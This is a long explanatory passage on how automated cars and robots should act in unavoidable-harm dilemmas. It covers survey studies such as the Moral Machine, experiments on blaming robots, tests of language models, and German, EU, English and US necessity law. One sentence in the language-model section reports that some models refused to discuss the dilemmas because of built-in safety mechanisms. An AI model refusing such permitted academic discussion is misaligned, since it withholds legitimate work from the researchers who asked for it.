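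Baum and colleagues object that rewards require designers to put a number on how moral an action is, and that the trained agent cannot give a reason for what it does. Dargasz adds that scoring outcomes tends to commit the designer to consequentialism, the view that only consequences make actions right or wrong. Rewards can also unintentionally favour the wrong people. Hölzer warns that a system built to minimise the number of crashes might shift danger from people in cars to pedestrians and cyclists, even as the number of crashes falls.

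Dianzhao Li and Ostap Okhrin tried to avoid this in *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025). Their reinforcement learning system is penalized for ethical risk, which combines the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm, as in Munich. During training it revisits rare, high-risk events more often than ordinary ones, so that it doesn't learn almost entirely from uneventful driving. The learned part chooses a target for the car's movement, and conventional software plans a smooth path to it and controls the steering and speed.

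Li and Okhrin trained and tested the system in simulations based on recorded traffic, including pedestrians and cyclists. It reduced risk more than the systems they compared it with and still drove well. This is evidence that a driving system can learn to respond to a moral penalty. But we can't tell from a lower average risk what the car would do in a particular forced choice, and a neural network can behave unpredictably in situations unlike those it trained on. A proof like Dennis's is also much harder to obtain for a large network than for a short list of ranked principles.

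A designer can combine the two approaches by letting a network propose actions and having explicit rules remove the unacceptable ones. The moral shield on Baum's delivery agent works this way. An ordinary filter might reject every action in a forced choice, but Baum's keeps only a set of duties that at least one action can satisfy. A similar filter on a car could enforce Hölzer's default of braking in a straight line whenever a collision is unavoidable, whatever the network had learned. Either filter would still depend on other software to correctly detect anyone on the bridge or in the road, and in a real car that software is usually a neural network too.

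## What do people expect a robot to do?

Each of these programs gets its values from people, whether a group of ethicists, a judge who corrects a simulated agent, or the 247 respondents to Geisslinger's survey. Since 2015, researchers have put similar questions to far larger groups. People mostly want a robot to save more lives rather than fewer, and they care a good deal about who caused the danger. Many of their other answers depend on how researchers ask the question.

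### Cars that people praise but would rather not buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reported six online surveys of Americans. In the first, 182 people considered a car that must kill either ten pedestrians or its only passenger, and 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. In the second, of 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians the car could save.

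People were less willing to buy such a car. In the third survey, 259 people rated how likely they were to buy a car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that would always protect its passengers, but 19 for one that would sacrifice the buyer and a relative to save more people. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several crash programs. A program that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car to buy.

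Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people want others to follow a rule they would like to avoid themselves. Gogoll and Müller want the state to resolve such dilemmas by law, but the participants in Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys didn't want that either. In the fifth survey, the 376 participants' average agreement with legally requiring the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale, even when it would save ten lives. In the sixth, 393 participants rated their likelihood of buying a car at a median of 59 if it was unregulated and 21 if the government required it to minimise deaths.

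Such a law could therefore lead to more deaths by delaying safer cars. Suppose automated cars would save 10,000 lives a year in some country, and compulsory self-sacrifice would save another 10. If the law delayed the cars by one month, about 830 more people would die, and the law would take over 80 years to save that many.

That calculation assumes people would act as they told the researchers they would. In 2015 nobody could buy a driverless car, and the surveys made fatal crashes the most prominent thing about them. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns against drawing early conclusions from such surveys, which may not reflect the real situation. Robotaxi passengers today are choosing a ride rather than buying a car, and they probably think more about the fare than about crash settings. Bonnefon and colleagues themselves expected that opinion on such a new issue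 might change.

### Forty million decisions

The three researchers also worked on the Moral Machine, a website that presented crash dilemmas to visitors. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

In one dilemma, a driverless car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside. Visitors to the website click on the outcome they prefer, in sessions of 13 dilemmas. One of the 13 is completely random. The other 12 come from about 26 million possibilities and test six features in turn: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The website also randomly varies who dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing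 legally.

Because so many features varied at once, the researchers could tell little from a single answer about why the visitor gave it. With millions of answers, they could estimate how much each feature changed a character's chance of being spared, averaged over all the others. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and young people over old. Young characters were spared 49 percentage points more often than old ones, which corresponds to sparing the young about three times in four in a straight choice between a young group and an old one.

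Visitors only weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers, or to keep the car on its course. They also tended to spare women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people. Almost 493,000 visitors gave details such as their age, income, politics and religion, and none of these reversed any preference.

Nationality made a bigger difference. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their answers, and found three clusters:

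- A Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- An Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for the young over the old was much weaker.
- A Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. It favoured women and fit people more strongly, and its preference for humans over pets was weaker.

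Participants from individualistic cultures put more weight on saving the larger number of people. Those from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally.

The sample is huge but not representative, since people chose to visit the site. Awad and colleagues think it resembles the tech-savvy internet users who might adopt driverless cars early. They also acknowledge that the dilemmas unrealistically give the car perfect knowledge of who everyone is and who will die. Visitors can't choose to have the car brake in its lane, which Davnall and Hölzer consider the best response to most unavoidable collisions.

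### When people can choose equal treatment

The website also didn't let visitors answer that a person's gender or age shouldn't matter. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people have that option. They divided 2,352 people in the United States and Britain into two groups. One group had to choose, for example, between a car that kills men to save women and a car that does the reverse, and 87.7% chose to save the women. The other group could also choose a car that treats men and women equally, and 97.9% did. About 80% wanted equal treatment for children and elderly people. But most people still wanted the car to save a larger group over a smaller one.

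The Moral Machine team replied that the comparison was unfair because the first two options mention killing, while the third mentions only equal treatment. The team suggested that fewer people would choose a car that "indiscriminately" kills children and elderly people. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection in a second study of 843 Americans, where the third option was a car that decides whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it, including 92.6% for gender and 84.7% for social status, but the new wording reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. On lawfulness, 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law.

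The team also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had moved sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Most still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For gender and fitness, the most common answer was equality. Visitors had spared high-status characters in the dilemmas but wanted equal treatment when they set the slider for social status. These results may underestimate support for equality, because each slider started at a position based on the visitor's earlier choices, and people often don't move far from a starting point.

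Both sides agree on saving more lives and on ignoring social status. They disagree mainly about age. The dilemmas and sliders show a strong preference for saving the young, while the three-way question shows a large majority for treating young and old equally. A person could hold both views by thinking that a child's death is worse but that a machine shouldn't use age to decide whom to save.

Even if everyone agreed that a car should treat people equally and ignore gender, a designer would still have to decide where it should steer when it must hit either a man or a woman. The car could choose at random, or brake in its lane and hit whoever is ahead. In a third study by Bigman and Gray, 89.9% of 993 people preferred a car that used only facts about the situation, such as the number of people and whether the car would have to swerve, to one that also considered personal features. Neither team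 asked how to divide risks of different sizes. Geisslinger's survey did, with questions much closer to what a planner has to calculate, but its sample was far smaller.

### Blaming robots and blaming people

People may also expect a robot to act differently from a person in the same position. Bertram Malle and colleagues tested this in 2015 with a version of the trolley problem in which either a human or a robot could kill one person to save five. According to the summary in *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023), people blamed the human more for killing the one than for letting the five die, but blamed the robot equally for either choice. They also rated it more wrong for the human to intervene and more wrong for the robot to do nothing.

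Perhaps people find a human's inaction easier to understand than a robot's. Someone who can't bring himself to kill a stranger has a familiar excuse, but people may wonder why anyone gave the job to a robot that does nothing. In a 2021 study, people in both Japan and the United States also judged inaction more harshly in a robot than in a human.

The robot's appearance matters too, but the evidence conflicts. In a follow-up experiment by Malle's team, people judged a humanoid robot much as they judged a human, but still judged a machine-like robot differently. Another group found that people thought decisions were less moral when a robot with a human-like face made them than when a human or a plainer robot did.

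Because a car looks like a machine, Malle's results suggest that people might object more if it kept going towards five pedestrians than if a human driver did. That would be a problem for designers who want cars to brake in a straight line. But braking as hard as possible is different from doing nothing, and the trolley experiments didn't include braking as an option.

### Rescuing the people who caused the accident

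Sundvall and colleagues removed the option of doing nothing. In their story, two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three fall into cold water. A human or robot lifeguard has time to save either the two motorboaters or the fisherman. They ran seven randomised experiments with 3,752 participants in total, along with a large web survey.

In the first experiment, 216 people in Finland each judged one version of the story. When the lifeguard was a robot, they rated saving the innocent fisherman about one point higher on a seven-point scale than saving the two drunk motorboaters. When the lifeguard was human, the gap was 0.3 points, which could have been due to chance.

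The web survey, run with the Finnish public broadcaster Yle, included only questions about the robot. It described the drunken crash and then a version in which a motor fault caused the accident. Each question received 18,000 to 20,000 answers.

| Cause of the crash | Robot saves | Average rating (1–7) | Rated "very acceptable" | Rated "not acceptable at all" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drunk motorboaters | The fisherman | 6.32 | 72.5% | 2.8% |
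| Drunk motorboaters | The two motorboaters | 2.94 | 12.8% | 36.8% |
| Motor fault | The fisherman | 4.93 | 36.5% | 8.3% |
| Motor fault | The two motorboaters | 5.10 | 38.6% | 8.4% |

Fault changed the answers a lot. When nobody was to blame, people found it almost as acceptable to save one person as to save two. This seems to support Anscombe, who thought a rescuer doesn't act badly by helping the smaller group, but it could also be an effect of question order. The survey always presented the drunken version first, so people may still have been thinking about the innocent fisherman when they reached the second one.

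A later experiment avoided that problem. Its 915 participants read about a crash in which either everyone was drunk or nobody was. They clearly preferred the lifeguard to save two people rather than one, even when everyone was drunk. That suggests people in the earlier experiments mainly wanted to protect the innocent, not to punish the guilty. Participants rated a robot that saved only one person about half a point less acceptable than a human who did the same, but they judged the robot and the human alike for saving two.

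Two other experiments, one with 912 English speakers and one with 811 people in the Czech Republic, included a version in which a lifeguard could save either a drunk fisherman who was at fault or two innocent motorboaters. People rated saving the fisherman 0.7 to 0.8 points less acceptable from a robot than from a human. Overall, they judged the robot more harshly mainly when they already thought the choice was wrong. The victims' fault had a larger effect than their number, and whether the lifeguard was a robot had a much smaller effect than either.

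Preferences about fault appear in three kinds of study, since the Moral Machine's visitors and just over half of Bigman and Gray's participants also favoured people who obeyed the law. This gives Kauppinen's principle of liability some popular support. The lifeguard results may not apply directly to cars, however, because a lifeguard only chooses whom to help, whereas a car injures the person it steers into.

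### What language models choose

Researchers now put the same dilemmas to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, partly because companies are building these models into systems that make decisions affecting people's safety.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models match the preferences of the Moral Machine's visitors more closely, and that the improvement follows a power law. A law of this kind has the form

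distance from human preferences = *c* × (model size)^(−α)

where *c* and α are constants. Each tenfold increase in size then removes the same fraction of the remaining distance. If α were 0.1, an invented value, a model ten times larger would be about 21% closer to the human answers, and one a hundred times larger about 37% closer.

A model that matches people's choices more closely isn't necessarily better. The Moral Machine's visitors spared executives over homeless people, then rejected that preference when they could set a slider. A model that reproduced their choices perfectly would also reproduce that bias. LaCroix's objection to benchmarks applies here too.

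Other studies test more than whether models agree with people. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) gives models 27 trolley cases, from the classic one to absurd variants, and compares their decisions with over 100 million human votes. It also tests whether a model's explanation fits its decision and whether details such as a bribe or a family tie affect the decision. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* tests how stable such judgements are, using Moral Machine scenarios from Takemoto's earlier study of GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models. Stability matters because if rewording a question changes a model's answer, there is no settled preference to compare with people's.

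In initial tests for *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), some models frequently refused to discuss the dilemmas because of built-in safety mechanisms. A car that can no longer stop doesn't have that option, because it will hit somebody anyway. The study then trained models on different moral preferences and compared their judgements with human ones. If training can change a model's answers in this way, those answers are evidence of what its developer chose to teach it, not an independent opinion about what a robot should do.

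All of these tests use written questions, so a model can write that a car should swerve without having to detect a pedestrian or control a skid.

### Should the majority decide?

Awad and colleagues argue that neither engineers nor ethicists should settle these rules by themselves, because anyone who walks near a road bears some of the risk from automated cars and so has a claim to be heard. They add that even a perfect rule would save nobody if people refused to use the cars or to tolerate them on the road. They don't conclude that governments must obey the majority. The German rules forbid choosing by age, for example, and Awad and colleagues advise officials who follow this rule to be ready to explain it when a car kills children in a dilemma.

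If the main reason for consulting the public were to gain acceptance, car buyers would have the most influence, and Bonnefon's surveys suggest that they would choose to protect themselves. Legitimacy is a better reason because it requires giving pedestrians an equal say.

A majority can also be prejudiced. Bigman and Gray imagine a Moral Machine that makes people choose between black and white victims. The results might well reveal a racial bias, but few people would want racist cars on the road. The actual Moral Machine data contain a milder version of this problem. People in countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly, and the preference for sparing women was weaker in countries where women have worse prospects for health and survival. A manufacturer that adapted its cars to local opinion would add to existing disadvantages.

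Some researchers think cars should copy what people do rather than what they say. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review, quotes the view that a machine's ethical decisions should be based on the decisions humans make in the same context. In an early study of this kind, *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), people drove a virtual car towards obstacles in two lanes and generally spared the larger number. But people also do things at the wheel that they wouldn't defend afterwards. One expert interviewed for *All things equal* thought that cars should protect their occupants because human drivers are selfish by nature, but the same reasoning would also justify letting cars speed.

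Public opinion is also hard to identify. In Bonnefon's surveys, most people thought self-sacrifice was moral, but on average they opposed a law requiring it. A government could therefore claim public support for either policy. Awad and colleagues expect opinions may change again once cars have killed real, identifiable people.

Even stable opinions don't always lead to a decision. For example, the public could divide equally among three of the principles in the earlier case, where a car could brake towards two pedestrians, hit a wall and endanger its passenger, or change lanes and endanger a cyclist.

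| Third of the public | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the fewest expected deaths | Wall | Next lane | Brake |
| Wants the lowest maximum risk | Brake | Wall | Next lane |
| Puts the passenger first | Next lane | Brake | Wall |

Two-thirds prefer the wall to the next lane, two-thirds prefer the next lane to braking, and two-thirds prefer braking to the wall. Whichever option the government picks, a majority would prefer another. The French mathematician Condorcet described this voting paradox in the eighteenth century. It doesn't arise in every vote, but three familiar principles are enough to produce it here.

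*Goodness behind a wheel* describes a more promising way to use opinion, a "hybrid" method that combines ordinary people's moral intuitions with expert judgement. Experts could discard preferences that rest on prejudice and check whether the rest survive a change of wording. The preference for saving more lives does well on that test, but the preference for sparing the young does not. A government that chose to favour the young would therefore need a justification other than the popularity of that preference.

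Awad and colleagues hope that their results will lead governments to hold public consultations. A useful consultation would give people the options a car really has, including braking in its lane, with estimated risks instead of certain deaths. People would also judge each rule both as pedestrians and as passengers. If they still wanted the car to spare whoever was innocent, engineers would have to explain how often the car could tell who that was. Respondents to the Finnish survey knew that the motorboaters were drunk, but a car's cameras may detect only someone stumbling into the road.

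## What does the law allow a robot to weigh?

A manufacturer can't simply program whichever rule most people prefer, because deliberately steering a car into somebody is normally a crime. Criminal law has long had rules for people who harm one person to save another in an emergency. Lawyers developed them for castaways, railway workers and drivers, who decided at the scene. Since 2021, Germany and the European Union have added rules for automated vehicles, but these settle only some forced choices.

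### Justified or only excused

A German court examines a killing in three steps. It asks whether the act fits the definition of an offence, whether it was wrongful, and whether the person was to blame for it. Someone who acted in an emergency may have a defence at the second or third step.

Under Section 34 of the German Criminal Code, necessity is a justification, which makes the act lawful. The act must be the only way to avert a present danger and an appropriate means of doing so, and the interest it protects must "substantially" outweigh the one it harms. A driver who smashes through a garden fence to avoid hitting a child easily meets this test.

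Section 35 covers necessity as an excuse. The act remains wrongful, but the person escapes punishment because of the pressure he was under. He must have acted to save himself, a relative or someone close to him from a danger to life, limb or liberty, and he generally loses the excuse if he caused the danger. The textbook example is a castaway who pushes another off a plank that can carry only one of them.

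The difference matters to the victim, who has to tolerate a justified act but may fight back against one that is merely excused. Santoni de Sio (2017), in *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity*, draws on the legal scholar George Christie to apply this distinction to the trolley problem. If the law justified throwing the switch, the lone workman's family could not lawfully stop the bystander, who could use force against them if they tried.

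The German criminal lawyer Hans Welzel described a similar case in 1951, sixteen years before Foot's tram. A runaway goods wagon is about to hit a passenger train and kill many people. A railway official switches it onto the only siding, where it kills three workmen, as he foresaw. Wörner, in *Der Weichensteller 4.0* ("Switchman 4.0"), sets out the usual analysis. Section 34 does not justify the official's act, because German lawyers do not weigh lives against one another. Section 35 does not excuse him, because the passengers are strangers to him. Most scholars would still excuse him under an unwritten rule for tragic cases, although its conditions are unclear. Leaving the points alone would have been lawful, however many passengers died. German law therefore gives nearly the opposite answer to Thomson, who thought that her bystander may turn the trolley.

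The law is more lenient when someone can only choose whom to help. A doctor with two free ventilators and five patients who arrive together has a duty to treat each patient but can treat only two. German law lets her choose, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. By the same reasoning, a rescue robot that can reach only one of two drowning people could lawfully go to either. But a doctor who disconnects one patient to treat another with better prospects may be committing a crime, because the first patient already had the ventilator.

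### The hijacked aircraft

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament authorised the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane that was about to be used as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court declared this part of the Aviation Security Act void in 2006, relying on the right to life and on the first article of the German constitution, which makes human dignity inviolable. The court reasoned that if the state killed innocent passengers to save people on the ground, it would be treating the passengers merely as a means of saving others. This objection did not extend to the hijackers. The court left open whether a pilot who fired anyway would be guilty of a crime.

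Most German criminal lawyers treat the judgment as decisive for section 34. On their reading, neither the group of fifty nor the group of three outweighs the other, so the equal value of lives can't by itself explain why the official must not switch the points. German lawyers also argue that the prohibition on killing is stricter than the duty to rescue, much as Foot thought, and that a person who is already safe has a stronger claim than one who can only hope for rescue.

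Other European countries need not follow Germany. Austria's constitution has no explicit guarantee of dignity, and Austrian lawyers disagree about whether a car may be programmed to kill the smaller number of people. The European Convention on Human Rights protects life in Article 2 but has no explicit dignity clause.

### Choosing the lesser evil

American law is more open to counting lives. The Model Penal Code, a template for state legislatures, justifies an act if the harm it avoids is greater than the harm that the law forbidding the act is meant to prevent. "Greater" is an easier standard to meet than "substantially outweighs", and five deaths are plausibly a greater harm than one. Santoni de Sio reports that, according to the official commentary, the drafters did not mean to exclude intentional homicide, but he also cites an early draft that does not address the question. Whatever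 the drafters intended, he finds that a simple count of lives is unpopular among lawyers.

English courts have been stricter. They convicted Dudley and Stephens, the sailors who ate the cabin boy, of murder, though the two served only six months. But in 2000 the Court of Appeal authorised surgeons to separate conjoined twins. The operation was certain to kill the weaker girl, but the stronger had a 94% chance of surviving it, and without it both would have died within months. Santoni de Sio points to three special features of the case: the weaker twin was, through no fault of her own, preventing the other's survival; she would soon have died anyway; and a court gave permission in advance.

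A car will hardly ever be in a comparable position. To find an example, Santoni de Sio has to imagine six vehicles about to fall from a bridge into a canyon. An automated car can save five of them by pushing the sixth, with a toddler inside, over the edge. He admits that this is far-fetched.

He also examines why lawyers resist adding up lives. Lives may have no common measure, or they may have one that nobody can apply reliably in an emergency. Or comparing them may be irrelevant, because each person has a right that others must respect. A faster computer would help only with applying a measure in an emergency.

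### What the German commission wrote

The twenty rules of Germany's Ethics Commission are recommendations, not law. Besides asking designers to prevent dilemmas, they put human life before property and bar choices by personal features such as age. Two of them go further into choices between lives:

- Rule 8 warns that a genuine choice between one life and another depends on the actual situation, so nobody can clearly standardise it or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question.
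- Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". It adds that those who create the risks of mobility "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

It is hard to see how a car could reduce the number of injuries without ever offsetting victims against one another, and the commission's members could not agree on an explanation. They observe that a programmer does not know who the victims will be. If a program lowers the risk to every road user equally, it serves the interests even of those it later sacrifices, so it might be compatible with human dignity. The members still refuse to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, but they think minimising the number of victims might be permissible if several people are already in imminent danger.

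The last exception would cover a case that the jurist Josef Kohler invented in 1915. A driver who can no longer stop has people ahead of him and on both sides, and will kill someone whichever way he steers. Kohler asked whether a court could punish the driver for his choice and answered "certainly not". But he was asking about punishing one man afterwards, so his answer doesn't determine how a manufacturer should program a million cars.

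The commission's rule also depends on who counts as uninvolved. A pedestrian on the pavement clearly does. In the earlier example, the cyclist in the next lane had nothing to do with the emergency, but she was taking part in traffic, so a lawyer could argue either way.

### What became law

German legislators adopted only some of these rules. Since 2021, section 1e of the Road Traffic Act has required a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

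1. Its design must avoid and reduce harm.
2. If harm to different legal interests is unavoidable, it must take their importance into account and give human life the highest priority.
3. If harm to human life is unavoidable whichever way the car goes, it must not weigh people further by personal characteristics.

The statute does not include the ban on offsetting victims or the rule about uninvolved people. A 2022 decree added what lawyers call the "Mercedes rule", named after the disputed statement that the company's cars would put their occupants first. Under this rule, if a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's, it must not put the occupants' protection ahead of theirs.

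The EU's Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, also requires a vehicle to brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and to minimise risks to its occupants and other road users. The vehicle must not apply "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans" or rank lives outside it below lives inside it. Its strategy should also take account of how vulnerable the road users are.

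Both passenger rules forbid a manufacturer to rank outsiders below passengers, but neither forbids ranking passengers below outsiders. In the worked case, the car may not endanger the cyclist just because its manufacturer ranked the passenger higher. It could brake towards the two pedestrians or hit the wall without breaking either rule.

In the United States, no federal or state rule addressed such dilemmas as of 2023. Arizona's 2021 statute requires a driverless car to reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails, but this doesn't help when the car can't stop in time. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 likewise sets a general standard based on the safety of careful and competent human drivers and does not rank potential victims.

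### Applying the rules

| Forced choice | Ethics Commission | German statute and decree | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty parked car or pedestrian | Hit the parked car | Hit the parked car | Hit the parked car, to minimise risk to people |
| Child or adult, at equal risk | Ignore age | Ignore age | Ignore age |
| Passenger or pedestrian on the pavement | Spare the pedestrian | No priority for the passenger | No priority for the passenger |
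| Five people ahead or one on the pavement | Spare the one | Open | Open |
| Five or one, all already in danger | Sparing the five may be permissible | Open | Open |

The rules are clearest when a robot must choose between property and a life. They are less clear when hitting a parked car carries a small risk for the passenger, because they don't specify how much risk to a life would justify wrecking somebody's property.

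The rules forbid the car to consider age when it must hit either a child or an adult, but they don't specify which of them it should hit. The ban is harder to apply when the risks differ. *Self-driving Cars in Dilemmatic Situations* (Coca-Vila, 2017) notes that the same accident might kill an elderly person and spare a young athlete. Suppose an impact would give an older pedestrian a 60% chance of dying and a younger one 30%. A car that minimises expected deaths would hit the younger one, even though it gives both lives equal weight. A court could regard this use of age as an ordinary estimate of harm or as weighing people by age. The EU's instruction to consider vulnerability supports the first reading, unless "vulnerability" only means that pedestrians and cyclists are more exposed than people in cars. A planner like the one from Munich avoids the problem because its harm formula doesn't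 include age.

The most important question the law leaves open is whether a robot may steer towards one person to avoid hitting five. A manufacturer could argue that doing so "reduces harm" under the German statute or "minimises risks" under the EU regulation. Most German lawyers would reply that the constitution forbids it. Until a court rules, the manufacturer has to decide what the robot will do.

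### Is a programmer ever in an emergency?

A human driver usually has some defence. If the driver of a full school bus can avoid a deadly obstacle only by running over a pedestrian on the pavement, German law does not justify the act but may excuse him because his own life is at stake. Drivers often react by reflex, and prosecutors seldom pursue them unless their carelessness created the danger. The programmer of an automated bus makes the same choice months or years earlier and is in no danger when making it.

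Wörner concludes that the programmer is in the switchman's legal position but without his excuse. The programmer has no excuse, statutory or otherwise, because no emergency forces the decision while writing the code. She also argues that nothing can justify a program that favours a car's occupants over other people. Not knowing whether anyone will die is a weak defence, because German law treats a killing as intentional if the killer thought a death possible and accepted it. A programmer could therefore, in theory, face a manslaughter charge. Wörner acknowledges that this result is sobering for the car industry, but she thinks that anyone who dislikes it must reopen basic questions of legal theory instead of adjusting the existing defences.

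Other German lawyers reject the comparison with the switchman, partly because a programmer can't choose to do nothing. Welzel's official could leave the points alone, but "brake and hold the wheel still" is as much an instruction as "swerve left", and on a bend it isn't clear what straight ahead means. Every possible program may kill somebody, so the programmer faces several prohibitions and can't obey them all. He is like a man whom a panicking crowd pushes forward until he must step on one of two fallen people. Since the law can't demand the impossible, it should let him choose.

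Wörner denies that prohibitions conflict in this way when someone programs a car, because the programmer could obey all of them by not writing the program. Her opponents answer that people would then keep driving themselves, and that human error causes 88% of accidents in Germany. This is a good reason to permit automated cars, but it doesn't help decide which way the cars should steer.

The opponents' other argument is that programming the car to steer towards the one person lowers everybody's risk in advance. When the programmer writes the code, the person who will later be on the pavement could just as well be one of the five in the road. Someone equally likely to be any of the six has a one in six chance of dying if the car steers towards the one, and a five in six chance if it doesn't. Seat belts also lower everybody's risk in advance, although they harm the wearer in about 1% of accidents.

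This argument is stronger, but it works only if everyone benefits. Suppose the program cuts most people's yearly risk of dying on the road from 10 in a million to 9, but raises it to 11 for people who usually walk alone. Those people would have no reason to agree to it. It also isn't enough that the victims are unknown in advance, because parliament didn't know who would be on the hijacked plane when it passed the Aviation Security Act. A more convincing difference is that shooting down a plane is almost certain to kill everyone on board, whereas a car usually imposes only a risk.

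Under English and American law, the programmer's calm is less of an obstacle to a necessity defence. The judges in the conjoined twins case allowed a planned killing after careful deliberation, so necessity can be a justification as well as an excuse for people under intense pressure. Santoni de Sio observes that if it were only such an excuse, it could never cover a programmed decision. A programmer could therefore plead necessity in principle, though the narrow limits of the twins case would usually defeat the plea.

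### Deciding by legal position

Coca-Vila thinks programmers need a rule in advance, not an excuse afterwards. He rejects both passenger priority and minimising total harm, because he thinks the law exists to protect each person's sphere of freedom, not to maximise the welfare of society as a whole. He would have the car examine each person's legal position in order:

1. If someone is fully to blame for the danger, others may direct the harm at him, as in self-defence. If he was merely careless, they may still do so unless the harm to him would be far worse than the harm they avoid.
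2. If nobody is to blame, the harm stays with the person on whom it would ordinarily fall.
3. That person may pass it to an outsider only if the interest at stake substantially outweighs the outsider's.
4. If two people are in the same position, the car draws lots.

At no stage does the car add lives together. Coca-Vila applies this order to five cases.

| Case | What the car does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
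| The brakes fail, and the car can save its passenger only by killing a pedestrian on the pavement | Lets the passenger die | The pedestrian has nothing to do with the danger |
| About ten young adults run recklessly into the road, and swerving would kill an elderly cyclist | Steers towards the group | They caused the danger, and ten lives do not outweigh one |
| The passenger will survive only if the car enters an emergency braking lane where two children are playing | Enters the lane | Runaway vehicles are expected to go there, so the danger falls on whoever is in it |
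| Braking saves a careless pedestrian but kills a motorcyclist following too closely | Draws lots | Both are equally responsible |
| The car must hit a motorcyclist without a helmet, who would die, or one with a helmet, who would be slightly hurt | Hits the one with the helmet | A life vastly outweighs a slight injury |

In the last case, Coca-Vila would let the rider without a helmet die if saving him put the helmeted rider at risk of even a broken bone, because riding without a helmet weakens a rider's claim to have someone else bear the harm.

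Coca-Vila's method gives definite answers where the German statute gives none, and it explains why a passenger can't buy priority over a pedestrian. But its result in the case of the two children is very hard to accept, because they have done nothing wrong and die so that someone who chose to travel by car can live. Coca-Vila relies on the purpose of the lane, but drivers also expect it to be empty, and a small child can't be expected to know what it is for. Under the Ethics Commission's rule, the children would probably count as uninvolved, so the car would have to stay out of the lane.

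The method also requires the car to judge who was careless. A wrong guess in the second case could kill ten people, and German civil law does not hold children under ten responsible for such accidents.

### What the maker of a dangerous machine owes

Santoni de Sio gives fault much less weight. In an English case from 2003, a pedestrian who crossed against the lights bore 80% of the liability for his injuries, but the driver still had to pay the rest because he should have kept a better lookout. A judge in another case explained that cars are "potentially dangerous weapons". In criminal law, a victim's carelessness excuses the driver only if it was the sole direct cause of the death. Santoni de Sio expects manufacturers to owe at least as much care as drivers do, and draws several conclusions:

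- A car may damage property to protect people, and perhaps must. An American court cleared a lorry driver who had done so to avoid an oncoming vehicle.
- It should not have a program that systematically hits people who would be safe but for its decision.
- It may not aim at a pedestrian or cyclist if it could hit another vehicle instead, even if that person was careless.
- It may not choose which vehicle to hit by how well the vehicle protects its occupants.

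Santoni de Sio doesn't think a contract with the buyer changes what a manufacturer owes to strangers. A contract does matter between an operator and its passengers. In 1842 an American court tried a sailor named Holmes, whose crew had thrown 14 passengers out of an overcrowded lifeboat. The judge told the jury that sailors must put passengers before themselves, except for the few sailors needed to navigate. Santoni de Sio infers that the operator of an automated bus may not put the safety of its staff on board ahead of the passengers' safety.

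In the case of the ten reckless young adults, his principles seem to lead to the same result as Coca-Vila's, but for a different reason. The car should not turn towards the cyclist, whoever was at fault, because she would be safe if it didn't. When a passenger's life conflicts with a pedestrian's, he thinks the car must probably spare the pedestrian, though he would much rather engineers and road planners prevented the situation.

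These principles rule out some options but often don't determine which one to choose. For example, they don't determine which of two groups of pedestrians a car should hit if both are already in its path and it must hit one. Santoni de Sio would leave such decisions to a public authority, preferably an elected one.

### Putting numbers in the law

Kirchmair, who with Paulo criticised the Munich planner, thinks the legislature should settle the choice between a larger and a smaller group. He argues from Article 2 of the European Convention, which obliges states not to take life and to take reasonable steps to protect it. In his view, the article neither requires nor forbids programming a car to save the larger number. But a state that requires this is responsible for the deaths of the smaller group, while a state that forbids it lets the larger group die. If the state doesn't legislate, manufacturers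 decide. Even a random choice needs a justification, because when the choice is between one certain death and five, it causes three deaths on average instead of one.

Kirchmair's central claim is that car crashes involve probabilities, not targeted killings. He argues that a car steering towards the smaller group improves the chance of avoiding harm, which he distinguishes from offsetting one life against another. He finds some support in a European Court of Human Rights judgment on the siege of a Moscow theatre, where Russian forces used a dangerous gas against hostage-takers and also exposed the hostages to it. The court accepted the use of the gas, partly because the hostages had a real chance of survival. Kirchmair concedes that the comparison is limited because the gas was meant to save the same people it endangered, whereas a pedestrian on the pavement gains nothing when a car turns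 towards him.

He also suggests that the duty to protect life may favour the larger group even when the smaller group is almost certain to die. The appeal to probability then gives the argument little support. The car would be doing nearly what the German court forbade the air force to do, and the argument would have to rest on the benefit everyone could expect in advance.

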